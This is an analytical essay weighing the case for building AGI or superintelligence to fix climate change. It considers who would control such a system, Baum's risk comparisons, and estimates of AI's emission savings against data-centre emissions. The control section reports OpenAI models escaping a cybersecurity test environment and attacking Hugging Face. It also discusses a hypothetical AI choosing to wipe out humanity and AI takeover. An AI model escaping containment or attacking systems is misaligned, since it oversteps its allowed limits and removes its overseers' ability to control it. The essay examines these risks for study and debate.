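# Building Advanced AI to Solve Climate Change and Other Global Problems: Who Would Control It

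## The argument for such a project and the worry about control

Some AI developers and philosophers argue that humanity should build highly capable AI soon because it could solve climate change and reduce other global dangers. Some critics doubt that solving climate change requires such a system, or that anyone could finish it in time. Others accept that it might work but ask who would control it, since a system powerful enough to fix the climate would also serve many other purposes, and the organisations able to build one are large companies and governments with their own aims.

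Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, uses a stricter definition. He told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that AGI should have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, and his test is whether a system could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, describes it more loosely as the point where AI can outperform the smartest humans. Neither term has an exact definition, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, declines to give one. When someone promises that AI will help with climate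 change, "AI" may mean a weather model that scientists already use or a machine that nobody has built.

Frontier developers are organisations that build the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The heads of all three have made promises about the climate.

### The argument for building

Advocates usually give the argument in a sentence or two of an interview or essay. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

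1. Climate change, or some wider set of global dangers, is grave.
2. Present efforts against it are failing.
3. Advanced AI could solve it.
4. Waiting costs lives, or adds to the chance that humanity does not survive.
5. So a project to build such AI should go ahead, and soon.

Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that climate change is a grave problem, but they disagree about how grave. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), who oppose the race to AGI, call catastrophic climate change an existential risk in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They cite a United Nations report projecting that warming will pass the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C target and could reach 2.8°C by the end of the century. The philosopher Toby Ord points out, however, that many of the most dire predictions assumed an emissions path known as RCP 8.5, which the world is clearly no longer on. He does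 not think this is great news, only that it lowers the risk of the very worst outcomes. The difference matters here because gambling on advanced AI looks much harder to defend if civilisation would survive the damage from climate change than if the alternative were extinction.

Hassabis has stated the second premise bluntly. He told Perrigo he saw no way to solve the climate problem except through more technology, and added, "I don't think we're going to get collective action together quick enough". In February 2025, he spoke at a summit in Paris where governments had failed to agree on much. According to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules to control AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that the world seems to find this very difficult, giving climate as his example. He therefore uses the failure of nations to act together both as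 a reason for needing AI and as an illustration of why nations will struggle to govern it. He may well be right on both points, but an advocate who relies on the failure of climate diplomacy should explain why AI diplomacy would go better.

The weakest premise is that AI could solve the problem. James Temple (2024), writing in MIT Technology Review, called this "a promise that no one is in a position to make". Hattiangadi and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that an AGI might solve the climate crisis, but deny that anyone will build one before it is too late. Even an AI capable of solving the problem would not guarantee a solution. If it could design a cheap fusion reactor, people would still have to build the reactor and close coal plants, and the AI's owner may find it more profitable to use it for something else.

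Bostrom illustrates the harm of waiting with the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. That figure counts deaths from all causes. It supports haste if superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, as he expects, but it is not evidence that the climate requires haste.

Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish the conclusion. It must also be true that the benefit outweighs the danger of the AI itself, that no safer method would bring the same benefit, and that the people in charge of the system would choose to use it for that purpose. Most of the public argument has been about the first two points. The third, where the worry about control begins, gets far less attention.

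### Three versions of the proposal

The mildest version of the argument treats AI as a tool for climate research and energy, and it does not require AGI. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, makes this argument. In his December 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he called AI "a critical part of our response to known risks" such as climate change and pandemics. He gave the example of ClimaX, a Microsoft model that helps scientists understand weather and climate. His January 2024 letter, *The World Needs More Intelligence*, urged readers to "double down on AI" to solve problems of this size.

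Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also argues for using AI against climate change, but for a different reason. His company sells AI chips, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. He spoke to the journalist Ezra Klein for a New York Times podcast released on September 23, 2026. Noah Gordon, in Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026), reports that Huang conceded that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel", then advised anyone who wants to turn a corner on climate change to "lean into AI". Huang mentioned solar, fission, fusion and hydro but would not say which energy source would provide the solution. According to a Chinese summary of the interview by 冷眸, *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026), AI raises fossil fuel use in the short term and speeds up investment in sustainable energy in the long term. This is a forecast about what will attract investment, and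 it could come true without AI discovering anything.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, is harder to classify. In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", as Gordon quotes it, he puts his hopes in "atmospheric carbon removal and clean energy technology" and lab-grown meat, which are ordinary technologies that AI might help engineers improve. Hattiangadi and colleagues, however, say his more recent writing aims at a beneficial AGI that will solve the climate crisis outright.

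Sam Altman of OpenAI made that stronger claim, that superintelligence will solve climate change, in September 2024. His essay "The Intelligence Age", in a passage reproduced by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, lists "fixing the climate" with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics as triumphs that will eventually become commonplace. He expects them to come from "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy". Hassabis is more specific about how AI would help. When Perrigo asked him in 2025 for the best case if AGI arrives, he named fusion, better batteries and new superconductors. He also said he would be very worried about society if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way: "It's almost like the cavalry. I think we need the cavalry today."

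Bostrom's 2026 working paper goes further still and treats superintelligence as protection against global catastrophes in general. He writes that an aligned system, meaning one whose goals match what people intend, could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. It could also "generally steer or stabilize" developments that might otherwise ruin the future. His list does not include climate change, which would presumably be one problem among many.

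Evidence for one of these positions is not evidence for the others. A good weather model shows that AI is useful to climate science, but it is not evidence about whether superintelligence would prevent wars. The positions also differ in how much power they would give to the AI's owner. A program that forecasts monsoons gives its owner a little power, while a system that can steer world events would give its owner nearly as much power as a government, and possibly more.

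The mild version of such a project does not always stay mild. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Seth Baum (2014) distinguishes narrow AI, which is intelligent only in the domains its designers had in mind, from general AI, which is intelligent across many. He does not expect narrow AI to take over the world, because controlling the world requires abilities in many domains at once. A climate tool built on narrow AI raises few questions of control, but a frontier developer's general model still has its other abilities when it is used for a climate project.

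### Baum's great downside dilemma

Baum's paper helps in judging such proposals because he compares AGI with another risky remedy for global warming and asks whether each is worth the risk. He opens with the example of playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who is ill, with few years left and no money for treatment, might consider it. He concludes that "desperate circumstances can sometimes warrant taking desperate risks".

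He defines a great downside dilemma as any situation in which civilisation must choose whether to take a risk that would greatly improve the human condition if it succeeded and cause a catastrophe that could end civilisation if it failed. He finds two precedents. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small, recommended further work on the question, and went ahead. In 1974, astronomers at Arecibo in Puerto Rico beamed a message at a star cluster 25,000 light years away. They did not know whether a reply would be welcome, and this is still unknown.

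Baum compares AGI with solar geoengineering, which cools the Earth by reflecting sunlight, usually by putting particles into the stratosphere. He says the particles drop out within about five or ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stops suddenly, temperatures rise rapidly towards where they would have been without the intervention, which researchers call termination shock. Sensible managers would never let this happen in normal times, but a war or a pandemic might stop them from replacing the particles. The warming would then hit a population already suffering from the first disaster. Baum calls this a double catastrophe and thinks it could even end in extinction.

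Baum cites an estimate that puts the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year. This is a state risk, one that accumulates for as long as the world stays in its present condition. He concludes that nuclear war is virtually certain over the hundreds or thousands of years that warming may last. That is right at 1% a year, which leaves about a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years. At 0.1% a year, that chance is roughly 75%, and nuclear war becomes nearly certain only over millennia. Baum declines to give a verdict on geoengineering. He thinks it quite plausible that civilisation could endure ordinary warming but would collapse under termination shock, in which case the right course would be to abstain from geoengineering and accept the warming.

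AGI is similar, except that most of the danger comes at the launch. This makes it a step risk, a danger faced once, in moving to a new condition. Baum considers two cases. In the first, the AGI is equally likely to wipe out humanity or to double its population, with life as good as before. The expected population is then the same with or without the AGI, and if the chance of the good outcome rises to 51%, launching gives the higher expected population. Baum asks whether anybody would accept that gamble. The second case, which bears more directly on the proposals here, is whether people should launch an AGI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else, such as nuclear weapons or global warming.

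If only survival counts, launching the AGI is the better choice, with a 50% chance of survival against 40% without it. Baum leaves the question open, and there are good reasons to. The 50% assumes that a successful AGI removes every other threat. If some chance *r* of dying out remains after a successful launch, the chance of survival with the AGI is 0.5 × (1 − *r*). This exceeds 40% only if *r* is below 20%, so the AGI would have to cut the background risk from 60% to less than 20%. The example also treats the launch as a one-time choice. If the 60% risk builds up over a century, people have decades to reduce either risk before they decide.

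The example also allows only two outcomes after the launch, death and rescue. A third possibility is that the AGI works and obeys its owners, who use it to rule everyone else permanently. A reader who considers that as bad as extinction can substitute its probability for *r*. For that reader, a one-in-five chance of this outcome, given a successful launch, cancels the whole advantage. Not everyone will consider it that bad, since people living under a tyranny are at least alive, but leaving it out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it cannot happen.

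Baum argues that if desperation makes the gamble on AGI attractive, then relieving desperate conditions, whether by cutting greenhouse gas emissions or helping the world's poor, reduces the risk from AGI. He also lists technologies that improve matters without a comparable downside, including sustainable design and fusion power. But he acknowledges that AGI may grow out of ordinary computing that has its own economic value, so its arrival may not depend on whether anyone is desperate. Twelve years later, this caveat looks at least as important as his conclusion, because the companies now competing to build AGI would have commercial reasons to do so even if the climate were stable.

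Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette and prefers that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide on a dangerous operation and will die of the disease without it. Baum allows for desperate players too, so the two disagree less about gambling than about whom to count. For this paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, which judges a choice by its effects on people who already exist, all of whom are going to die. Baum also counts the many generations who might live later. His remedy of lowering emissions doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, because it would make the world less desperate but everyone now alive would still grow old. A judge should therefore ask a proponent early on whether the case rests on the climate or on mortality.

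### The worry about control

Baum compares a superintelligent AGI to the genie in *Aladdin*, which is all-powerful and obliged to serve its master. His genie stories are about careless wishes, where the master gets what he asked for and regrets it. The worry about control concerns a master who has no regrets at all. It too can go into premises:

1. A system able to solve climate change, or to hold off global catastrophes, is able to do much else.
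2. Whoever controls the system decides what else it does.
3. Those people have interests of their own, which can depart from everybody else's.
4. Others may be unable to correct or remove them.
5. So a project that fully achieves its stated purpose could still leave a few people in lasting control of matters that nobody handed over to them.

Control over advanced AI is concentrated when a few people can decide how it is used and others cannot check or remove them. Lock-in is the further stage, in which an arrangement of power or values can no longer be undone.

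The first premise is hard to dispute for general systems, and their builders do not dispute it. Hassabis calls AI a "dual purpose technology" and gives the example of a system that finds cures but could find toxins instead. The premise mostly fails for narrow climate models, so the worry mostly does not apply to them.

The second premise depends on how far ahead the project is. If rivals have systems just as good, no single owner decides much. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread capability further. Once such a model is released, Hassabis observes, the whole world can use it for anything. The premise is strong where the project holds a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The industry has discussed this possibility itself. In October 2026, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*,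 Altman told OpenAI employees about three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run. His account shows that the head of a frontier developer treats outright domination by one company as an option people have proposed, though it is not evidence that he favours it.

DeepMind's history shows how an owner's interests can affect what an AI is used for. Perrigo writes that when Hassabis joined Google, he extracted a pledge that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Ten years later the pledge was gone, and Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to militaries such as those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis defends the change on the grounds that the world has become more dangerous and that he no longer takes it for granted that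 democratic values will win out. Even if he is right, the purpose he had set for the technology changed when its owner's circumstances changed.

The most uncertain part is whether others could correct the controllers. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that Western citizens won democracy largely because they could withhold their labour and threaten to overthrow the state, and that AGI might take away both powers. Hassabis answered "Maybe" and suggested that people may have to evolve to something better than democracy. He said only that the problem of people who still want power in a world of plenty "has to be addressed politically". Courts, elections and rival governments exist, and the premise is only that they *may* not be enough. Still, someone who advocates AGI as a solution to global problems might be expected to have a fuller answer about who would control it.

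The worry about control is that an AI will do exactly what its controllers want, that their aims will be harmful, and that nobody else will be able to object. The better-known fear is that the AI itself will escape human control and do what nobody wants. An argument that answers one of these concerns may not answer the other. In his Senate statement, for example, Ng imagines that someone asks an AI to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that wiping out humanity is the best way. He gives this less than a 0.1% chance over a hundred years, then less than a 1% chance that other leading systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and less than a 1% chance that it gains the means. Multiplied together, these give a chance of less than one in ten million. Ng offers the calculation as an illustration of method and admits that its assumptions are debatable. Even if it is correct, it has no bearing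 on the worry about control, because none of its steps involves a person misusing the system. Elsewhere in the statement, Ng lists concentration of power among the harms he considers less catastrophic.

Huang's position has a similar gap. In 冷眸's summary, he treats loss of control as an engineering problem and says that a laboratory unable to control its own AI must close. A laboratory with perfect control over its AI would meet this strict standard whatever it went on to do.

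The two dangers can be hard to tell apart in practice. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Many reports described machines that had "gone rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues reject this description. They hold OpenAI fully responsible and see the company, rather than its models, as having escaped control. OpenAI had removed many of the safeguards and left the models running for weeks without adequate supervision.

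The remedies can also work against each other. In an interview of August 23, 2026, covered by the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026), Altman said he feared that AI would become so capable that humans lose control of it, and that in avoiding this, people would let power collect in a few companies, models or individuals. One closely guarded project might well be better at preventing an escape than twenty careless ones, but someone could also use it to run everything. Making AI more obedient is the obvious way to prevent an escape, but it also makes it more important who controls the AI, because an obedient system carries out its owner's intentions without resistance.

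Some supporters of AI share this worry. In the same 2024 essay in which he promises that AI will fix the climate, Altman warns that if AI stays scarce, there could be wars over it and it could become a tool for rich people, according to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*. He proposes making computing power cheaper. That would help people who want to use AI, but it is less clear whether it would help people who want a say in how the most powerful system behaves.

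### In what order to take the questions

Someone judging a particular proposal should first ask which of the three versions it involves and whether the problem requires that version. If existing technology and narrow AI are enough, the proposal loses its main justification, and the harder questions may never come up. If they are not enough, the next question is whether starting earlier is worth the added risk, and for whom, since the answer may differ between people alive now and later generations.

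It makes sense to ask about the people involved only after that. Who would control the project in practice rather than in name, and what do they want? How far could their control extend over rivals, governments, and the climate remedy itself, if that turns out to be something like geoengineering that a person can switch off? Realistic answers make it possible to compare candidates for running the project, such as a company, a government, or a group of governments. When people make that comparison too early, they tend to pick the institution they like best. The last question is what would limit the people in charge and whether those limits would still hold once the system worked, because the answer depends on all the others.

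## What climate change still needs and what AI can supply

Climate change needs superintelligence only if something is missing that more intelligence would supply. One way to test this is to ask what delays the replacement of fossil fuels, and what would change if much better thinking were available. Sometimes nobody knows how to do what is necessary. Sometimes engineers know how, but building takes many years. Some remedies cost more than anyone will pay, and others are affordable but governments, companies or voters refuse them. Many projects face several of these obstacles at once, but it helps to separate them because more intelligence would do a lot to reduce ignorance and perhaps very little to overcome refusal.

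### What delays decarbonisation

The argument that solving climate change requires new knowledge rests largely on unfinished technologies. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that almost half of the emission cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. These technologies have already been invented, but they still need engineering, testing and the first few plants, which usually lose money. AI can shorten some of that work. The share also shrinks without superintelligence, because a technology leaves the category once companies start selling it.

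Construction is slow for more practical reasons. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, charts the bottlenecks that delay new data centres on a timeline that runs to six years. They include transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines, which wind farms also need. Making more transformers requires more factories rather than a new theory.

The cost of clean energy depends partly on who can borrow. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources, according to Stern and colleagues, yet it received less than 2% of the investment in clean energy in 2023. They say that investors in poorer countries often perceive high risk because they have little information. AI could pool records of the results of past projects and give lenders a better estimate of that risk, which might make loans cheaper. This would work only if the people who hold the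 records agreed to share them.

Political refusal is a different kind of obstacle. A government can decline to tax carbon, approve a power line or close a coal plant that the country's engineers know how to replace. An AI could predict the consequences, but the government already employs people who do that.

### How much AI could save by 2035

The estimate by Stern and colleagues is among the most favourable to AI. They chose three sectors that together produce nearly half of global emissions: electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles. They rated how affordable, attractive and accessible each low-carbon product is, such as an electric car or a meat substitute, on five-step scales. They combined these ratings into a score and converted it into a market share using an S-curve, which reflects how new products tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market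 fills up. Finally, they judged how AI would change the ratings by 2035 and calculated the resulting difference in emissions.

They used a different method for electricity because they expect AI to have hardly any effect on how much solar and wind power people install. Both are already cheap and attractive. They credit AI with better forecasting and grid management, which they think could raise the output from a given amount of solar and wind capacity by up to 20%. This would save 1.8 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, Gt) of greenhouse gases a year. Vehicles add 0.5 to 0.6 Gt to the savings, mostly because AI makes it easier to share cars, and meat and dairy add 0.9 to 3.0 Gt. The total saving is 3.2 to 5.4 Gt a year by 2035.

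The top of that range depends heavily on food. It requires alternative proteins to win 27 to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI, and to cost no more than the traditional product in every category. That is a bold forecast about what people will eat in nine years, although AI may well find proteins with a better texture. Excluding meat and dairy, the saving drops to about 2.3 Gt. The S-curves come from the history of similar technologies, but the 2035 ratings are the team's own judgement. Outsiders cannot easily check them because Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the team work, holds the data and releases it only on request.

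Stern and colleagues calculate that these savings would close 36% of the gap between the emissions path the three sectors would otherwise follow and an ambitious one. Other measures would have to close the remaining 64%.

The IEA's own estimate is lower. *AI and climate change*, part of the agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI*, covers only AI applications that already exist, such as spotting methane leaks, tuning power plants and cement kilns, choosing better routes for vehicles and controlling the heating of buildings. If companies adopted these widely, they could save 1.4 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 5% of energy-related emissions, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). People who quote the figure tend to omit the agency's warning that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure such adoption, and that without it the effect could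 be marginal even in 2035.

The IEA's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, supports this warning. It describes a survey in which energy companies named the lack of digital skills as the largest barrier to using more AI. Fragmented data and worries about security also hold them back. If those barriers are overcome, the possible saving is now about 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of the world's final energy consumption.

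| Estimate | What it counts | Possible saving in 2035 | Data centre emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | AI in electricity, meat and dairy, and light road vehicles | 3.2–5.4 Gt | 0.4–1.6 Gt |
| IEA, 2025 | Existing AI applications, widely adopted | 1.4 Gt | roughly 0.35–0.5 Gt |
| IEA, 2026 | Well-documented AI uses, if barriers come down | 13 exajoules of energy | about 0.35 Gt |

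In the first two rows, the possible saving exceeds the emissions. The IEA's 2026 figures are in different units, so they cannot be compared directly. The emissions figures are more certain than the savings, because companies are already building the data centres, while the savings depend on what thousands of other firms decide to do.

### What the data centres use

Data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to consume 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. The newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in* notes that the agency's previous forecast for 2030, made a year earlier, was 945, so the forecast barely changed despite a year of heavy investment. The agency says shortages of equipment and grid connections rule out much faster growth for now. It expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or only 2% of emissions from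 electricity.

Ketan Joshi, a clean-energy analyst and a critic of the industry, thinks the damage is much larger. In *BRIEFING – State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (2026), he writes that AI may already emit more over its whole life cycle than all international aviation. Part of the difference is that the IEA's figure covers the electricity data centres use but leaves out making the chips and pouring the concrete. Emissions also depend on the fuel, and Joshi finds that a selection of major US projects is buying 70% fossil power, 15% grid power that is partly fossil, and 15% renewable power. These projects may not represent the whole industry, but the share of fossil plants in the US queue for grid connections rose from 26% to 51% in two years, and Joshi attributes the growth in proposed gas plants to data centres.

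Even if emissions were three times as high as the IEA expects, they would total about 1 Gt, still less than the 1.4 Gt that existing AI tools could save. But people's response to cheaper and better services could reverse this result. For example, if AI makes driverless cars convenient, passengers may switch to them from trains, which economists call a rebound effect. Stern and colleagues leave out such effects, as well as any help that AI gives to polluting industries. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) treats rebound effects as one of the main ways AI can spread environmental harm and includes oil and gas among its case studies.

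The IEA estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, it could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, which could cancel out the 3% saving. The agency stresses that energy policy and energy technology will matter far more than either effect, which suggests that AI plays a minor part in its forecasts. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia similarly said that fears of AI greatly worsening climate change look overstated, as do hopes that AI alone will solve the emissions problem.

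### Specialised tools or a general system

In his other 2026 study, *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi collected 154 claims of climate benefit from eight prominent sources and sorted them by the type of AI and the evidence given. Of these, 150 (97%) concerned what he calls traditional AI, such as predictive models and image recognition. The other four concerned consumer chatbots and similar products, and all came from one 2023 Microsoft document. Of the 154 claims, 26% cited published academic papers, 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited nothing. Joshi found no case in which a consumer system such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

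His best examples are about attribution. Google's 2025 environmental report credits a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels with helping partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions. The footnotes show that this figure includes all the emissions the panels avoided, even for panels that would have been installed without the tool. He also traced a popular claim, that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, to a consultancy's blog post that extrapolated from "experience with clients".

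The study still needs careful handling. Two of its eight sources are chapters of the IEA's report and a third is the paper by Stern and colleagues, so these three are not company publications. Joshi describes that paper's 36% as a reduction in global emissions, when it measures progress towards a target in three sectors. He also counts narrow uses of generative AI, such as a language model trained on climate reports, as traditional AI, which raises the 97%. Beyond Fossil Fuels, the campaign group behind the study, calls 74% of the claims "unproven" in the headline of *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), but 74% is the share that cited no published academic paper, and a claim without a citation may still be true.

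His main point still holds, that the useful tools and the ones that use a lot of electricity are mostly different products. He quotes David Rolnick, a co-founder of the group Climate Change AI: "We can have the former without the latter." The IEA's estimate supports this because it counts only existing applications, and Stern and colleagues say they also considered AI in its current form. The savings in both estimates are therefore available without AGI, and a government that wants them could pay for grid software and data sharing this year.

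The separation between general and specialised AI is less clean in research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models. It found that scientists use the two together, with Gemini for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions within a field. A chemist may use a specialised model to find a battery material and a general one to write the code that runs that model. This supports the case for good general assistants, which already exist, but gives little reason to build superintelligence.

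The case for far more capable AI must therefore rest on benefits that neither estimate includes. The IEA explicitly excludes breakthroughs. A general system might run whole research programmes across physics, chemistry and engineering, direct robots on a building site, or work out a treaty that everyone will sign. Nobody can credibly estimate how much these would cut emissions. They could save much more than 5.4 Gt, or they could arrive after most of the damage is done.

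### Discovery in 2026

AI has already made discoveries in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how well computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. In the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted a central assumption about which problems need exponential time. An internal Anthropic model had found the core algorithm with no human input. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

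These results show that AI can have ideas that experts lacked, but it is less clear how much they imply about batteries. A mathematical proof only has to be correct, and a program can check every step, so an AI can try many approaches and quickly learn which ones work. A new battery has to survive years of charging and a carbon store has to stay sealed, and someone must build and monitor them to find out whether they do.

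So far, work is piling up at the testing stage. The survey of 637 American and British scientists by Codreanu and colleagues found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*. A laboratory with more good ideas than it can test is better off than one with too few, but more ideas will bring fewer and fewer additional results unless testing speeds up as well. Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do very well. Most of the people who ran the survey work for Google, which has no obvious interest in finding such a limit.

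Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* sums up the findings in the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that the clearest breakthroughs so far are in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science, and that experimental validation is still slow and expensive. This is somewhat encouraging for energy research, which needs materials science. A DeepMind tool has proposed more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had identified before, but researchers still have to find out which ones are useful. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

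*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study for OpenAI, reports that 98% of respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The question was about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). The 250 respondents had all signed up for the product or a similar one, and their answers are forecasts that do not measure acceleration. Liao and colleagues also warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

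### Ten years of research, twenty of construction

Suppose a new energy technology needs 10 years of research and then 20 years of construction before it is in full use. AI that makes research ten times faster would cut the research to one year and the total from 30 years to 21. AI that does the research instantly would cut the total to 20, only one year less, because construction remains the bottleneck.

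If research takes *R* years, construction takes *C* years and AI multiplies the speed of research by *s*, the total time is *R*/*s* + *C* years. However large *s* becomes, the total never falls below *C*. Computer scientists call this rule Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

The gain depends on how much of the wait is research, and an advocate may fairly assume different proportions. A technology that needs 30 years of research and 10 of construction would take 13 years instead of 40. Commercial fusion might be an example. For solar panels and power lines, the research is largely done, so *R* and the gain are both close to zero. Anyone proposing to build superintelligence for the climate should say which technologies they expect it to speed up and how much of the wait for each is research.

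Saving nine years would also matter. Counting from 2026, the technology in the first example would be in full use in 2047 instead of 2056. If it avoided 1 Gt of emissions a year, the earlier date would avoid an additional 9 Gt. The example suggests that AI would not remove the need for construction, but that is not a reason to avoid using AI in research.

It also assumes that the AI is available today. If the AI arrives after *w* years, and scientists carry on with ordinary research until then, the remaining research takes (10 − *w*)/10 years and the total becomes 21 + 0.9*w*. With a five-year wait, the total is 25.5 years, so the AI saves half as much time. A country that stopped its own research and waited for the AI would need *w* + 21 years. If the AI took more than nine years to arrive, that country would finish later than it would have with ordinary research alone.

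### Whether AGI will arrive in time

Hattiangadi and colleagues call the expectation that companies will soon achieve AGI "baseless". They are responding to a paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, which predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and quickly become superhuman. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that nobody has a roadmap to AGI, since anyone who had one would have built it already, and that companies are therefore counting on AI to find the way by itself. They see no reason to expect AI to succeed if people do not know how to build a machine more intelligent than themselves. They add that writing and debugging code is not enough, and that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or a breakthrough in cognitive science.

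The 2026 results in mathematics make this argument hard to accept as it stands. Specialists did not know how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture either, and an AI found a way, so it is no longer safe to argue that machines cannot discover something because people have not. Hattiangadi and colleagues also show quite convincingly that the arrival of AGI is "highly uncertain", but their conclusion that any rational estimate of the danger from it must be vanishingly small does not follow, because uncertainty about the date does not make an early date improbable.

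AGI does not follow from AI's progress in mathematics. AI research resembles mathematics in one useful way, because researchers can score a new training method and compare it with the old one. But testing a training method is slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and much intellectual work produces no clear score. The 2026 record makes an early AGI more likely than it looked a year ago, and climate policy planners should treat it as a real possibility without counting on it.

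Their conclusion about the climate does not depend on the claim about AGI. They write that the world must cut emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to keep even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. If Chan's group is right about 2028, a new superhuman AI would have two years to achieve that cut. Many projects wait longer than that for a transmission line. An advocate can answer that 2030 is not a hard cutoff and that every tonne avoided afterwards still reduces warming. That is a good answer, but it gives up the claim that AI will enable the world to meet its near-term targets.

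### Faster construction and lower costs

One objection to the example is that AI could help with more than research. It could design parts that are easier to make, plan building sites, fill in permit applications and eventually run robots. In the example, halving the construction time as well would cut the total from 21 years to 11. That would save another 10 years, as much as instant research would, so the objection is a serious one.

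The IEA estimates that existing AI applications could unlock 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity and save up to $110 billion a year if the electricity industry adopted them widely. Much of this would come from running existing lines closer to their real limits, which would let companies put off building new ones. The agency also says that AI could cut the energy costs of heavy industry by 3 to 10 percentage points.

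But even the companies with the best AI still wait for grid connections and gas turbines, and the IEA expects a shortage of memory chips to last at least until the end of 2027. These companies have every reason to use their own models to build faster, and they more than tripled the capacity of their advanced AI data centres in 18 months. Money and priority seem to explain that speed better than AI does. The largest technology firms spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. A superintelligence with a workforce of robots might do far better, but somebody would first have to build the robots and the factories that make them.

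Those projects also compete with clean energy for resources. Joshi lists batteries, wind turbines, solar panels and finance among the resources that data centres divert from the energy transition, along with grid capacity that electric heating and transport will need. A race to build superintelligence may therefore delay clean energy construction in the short run, even though superintelligence is supposed to speed it up.

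Lower costs are the most persuasive part of the reply. When a clean product becomes cheaper than a dirty one, people buy it whether or not they care about the climate. Much of this has already happened with solar power, which is why Stern and colleagues think AI can add so little to its adoption. Carbon removal is harder, because nobody makes money by deploying it, yet Noah Gordon points out in Jacobin that climate models rely on it to grow about a thousandfold within two or three decades. Even if AI cut the price of removing a tonne by nine-tenths, somebody would still have to pay the rest every year for the benefit of everyone else, and whether anyone does is a political question.

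### A problem of will

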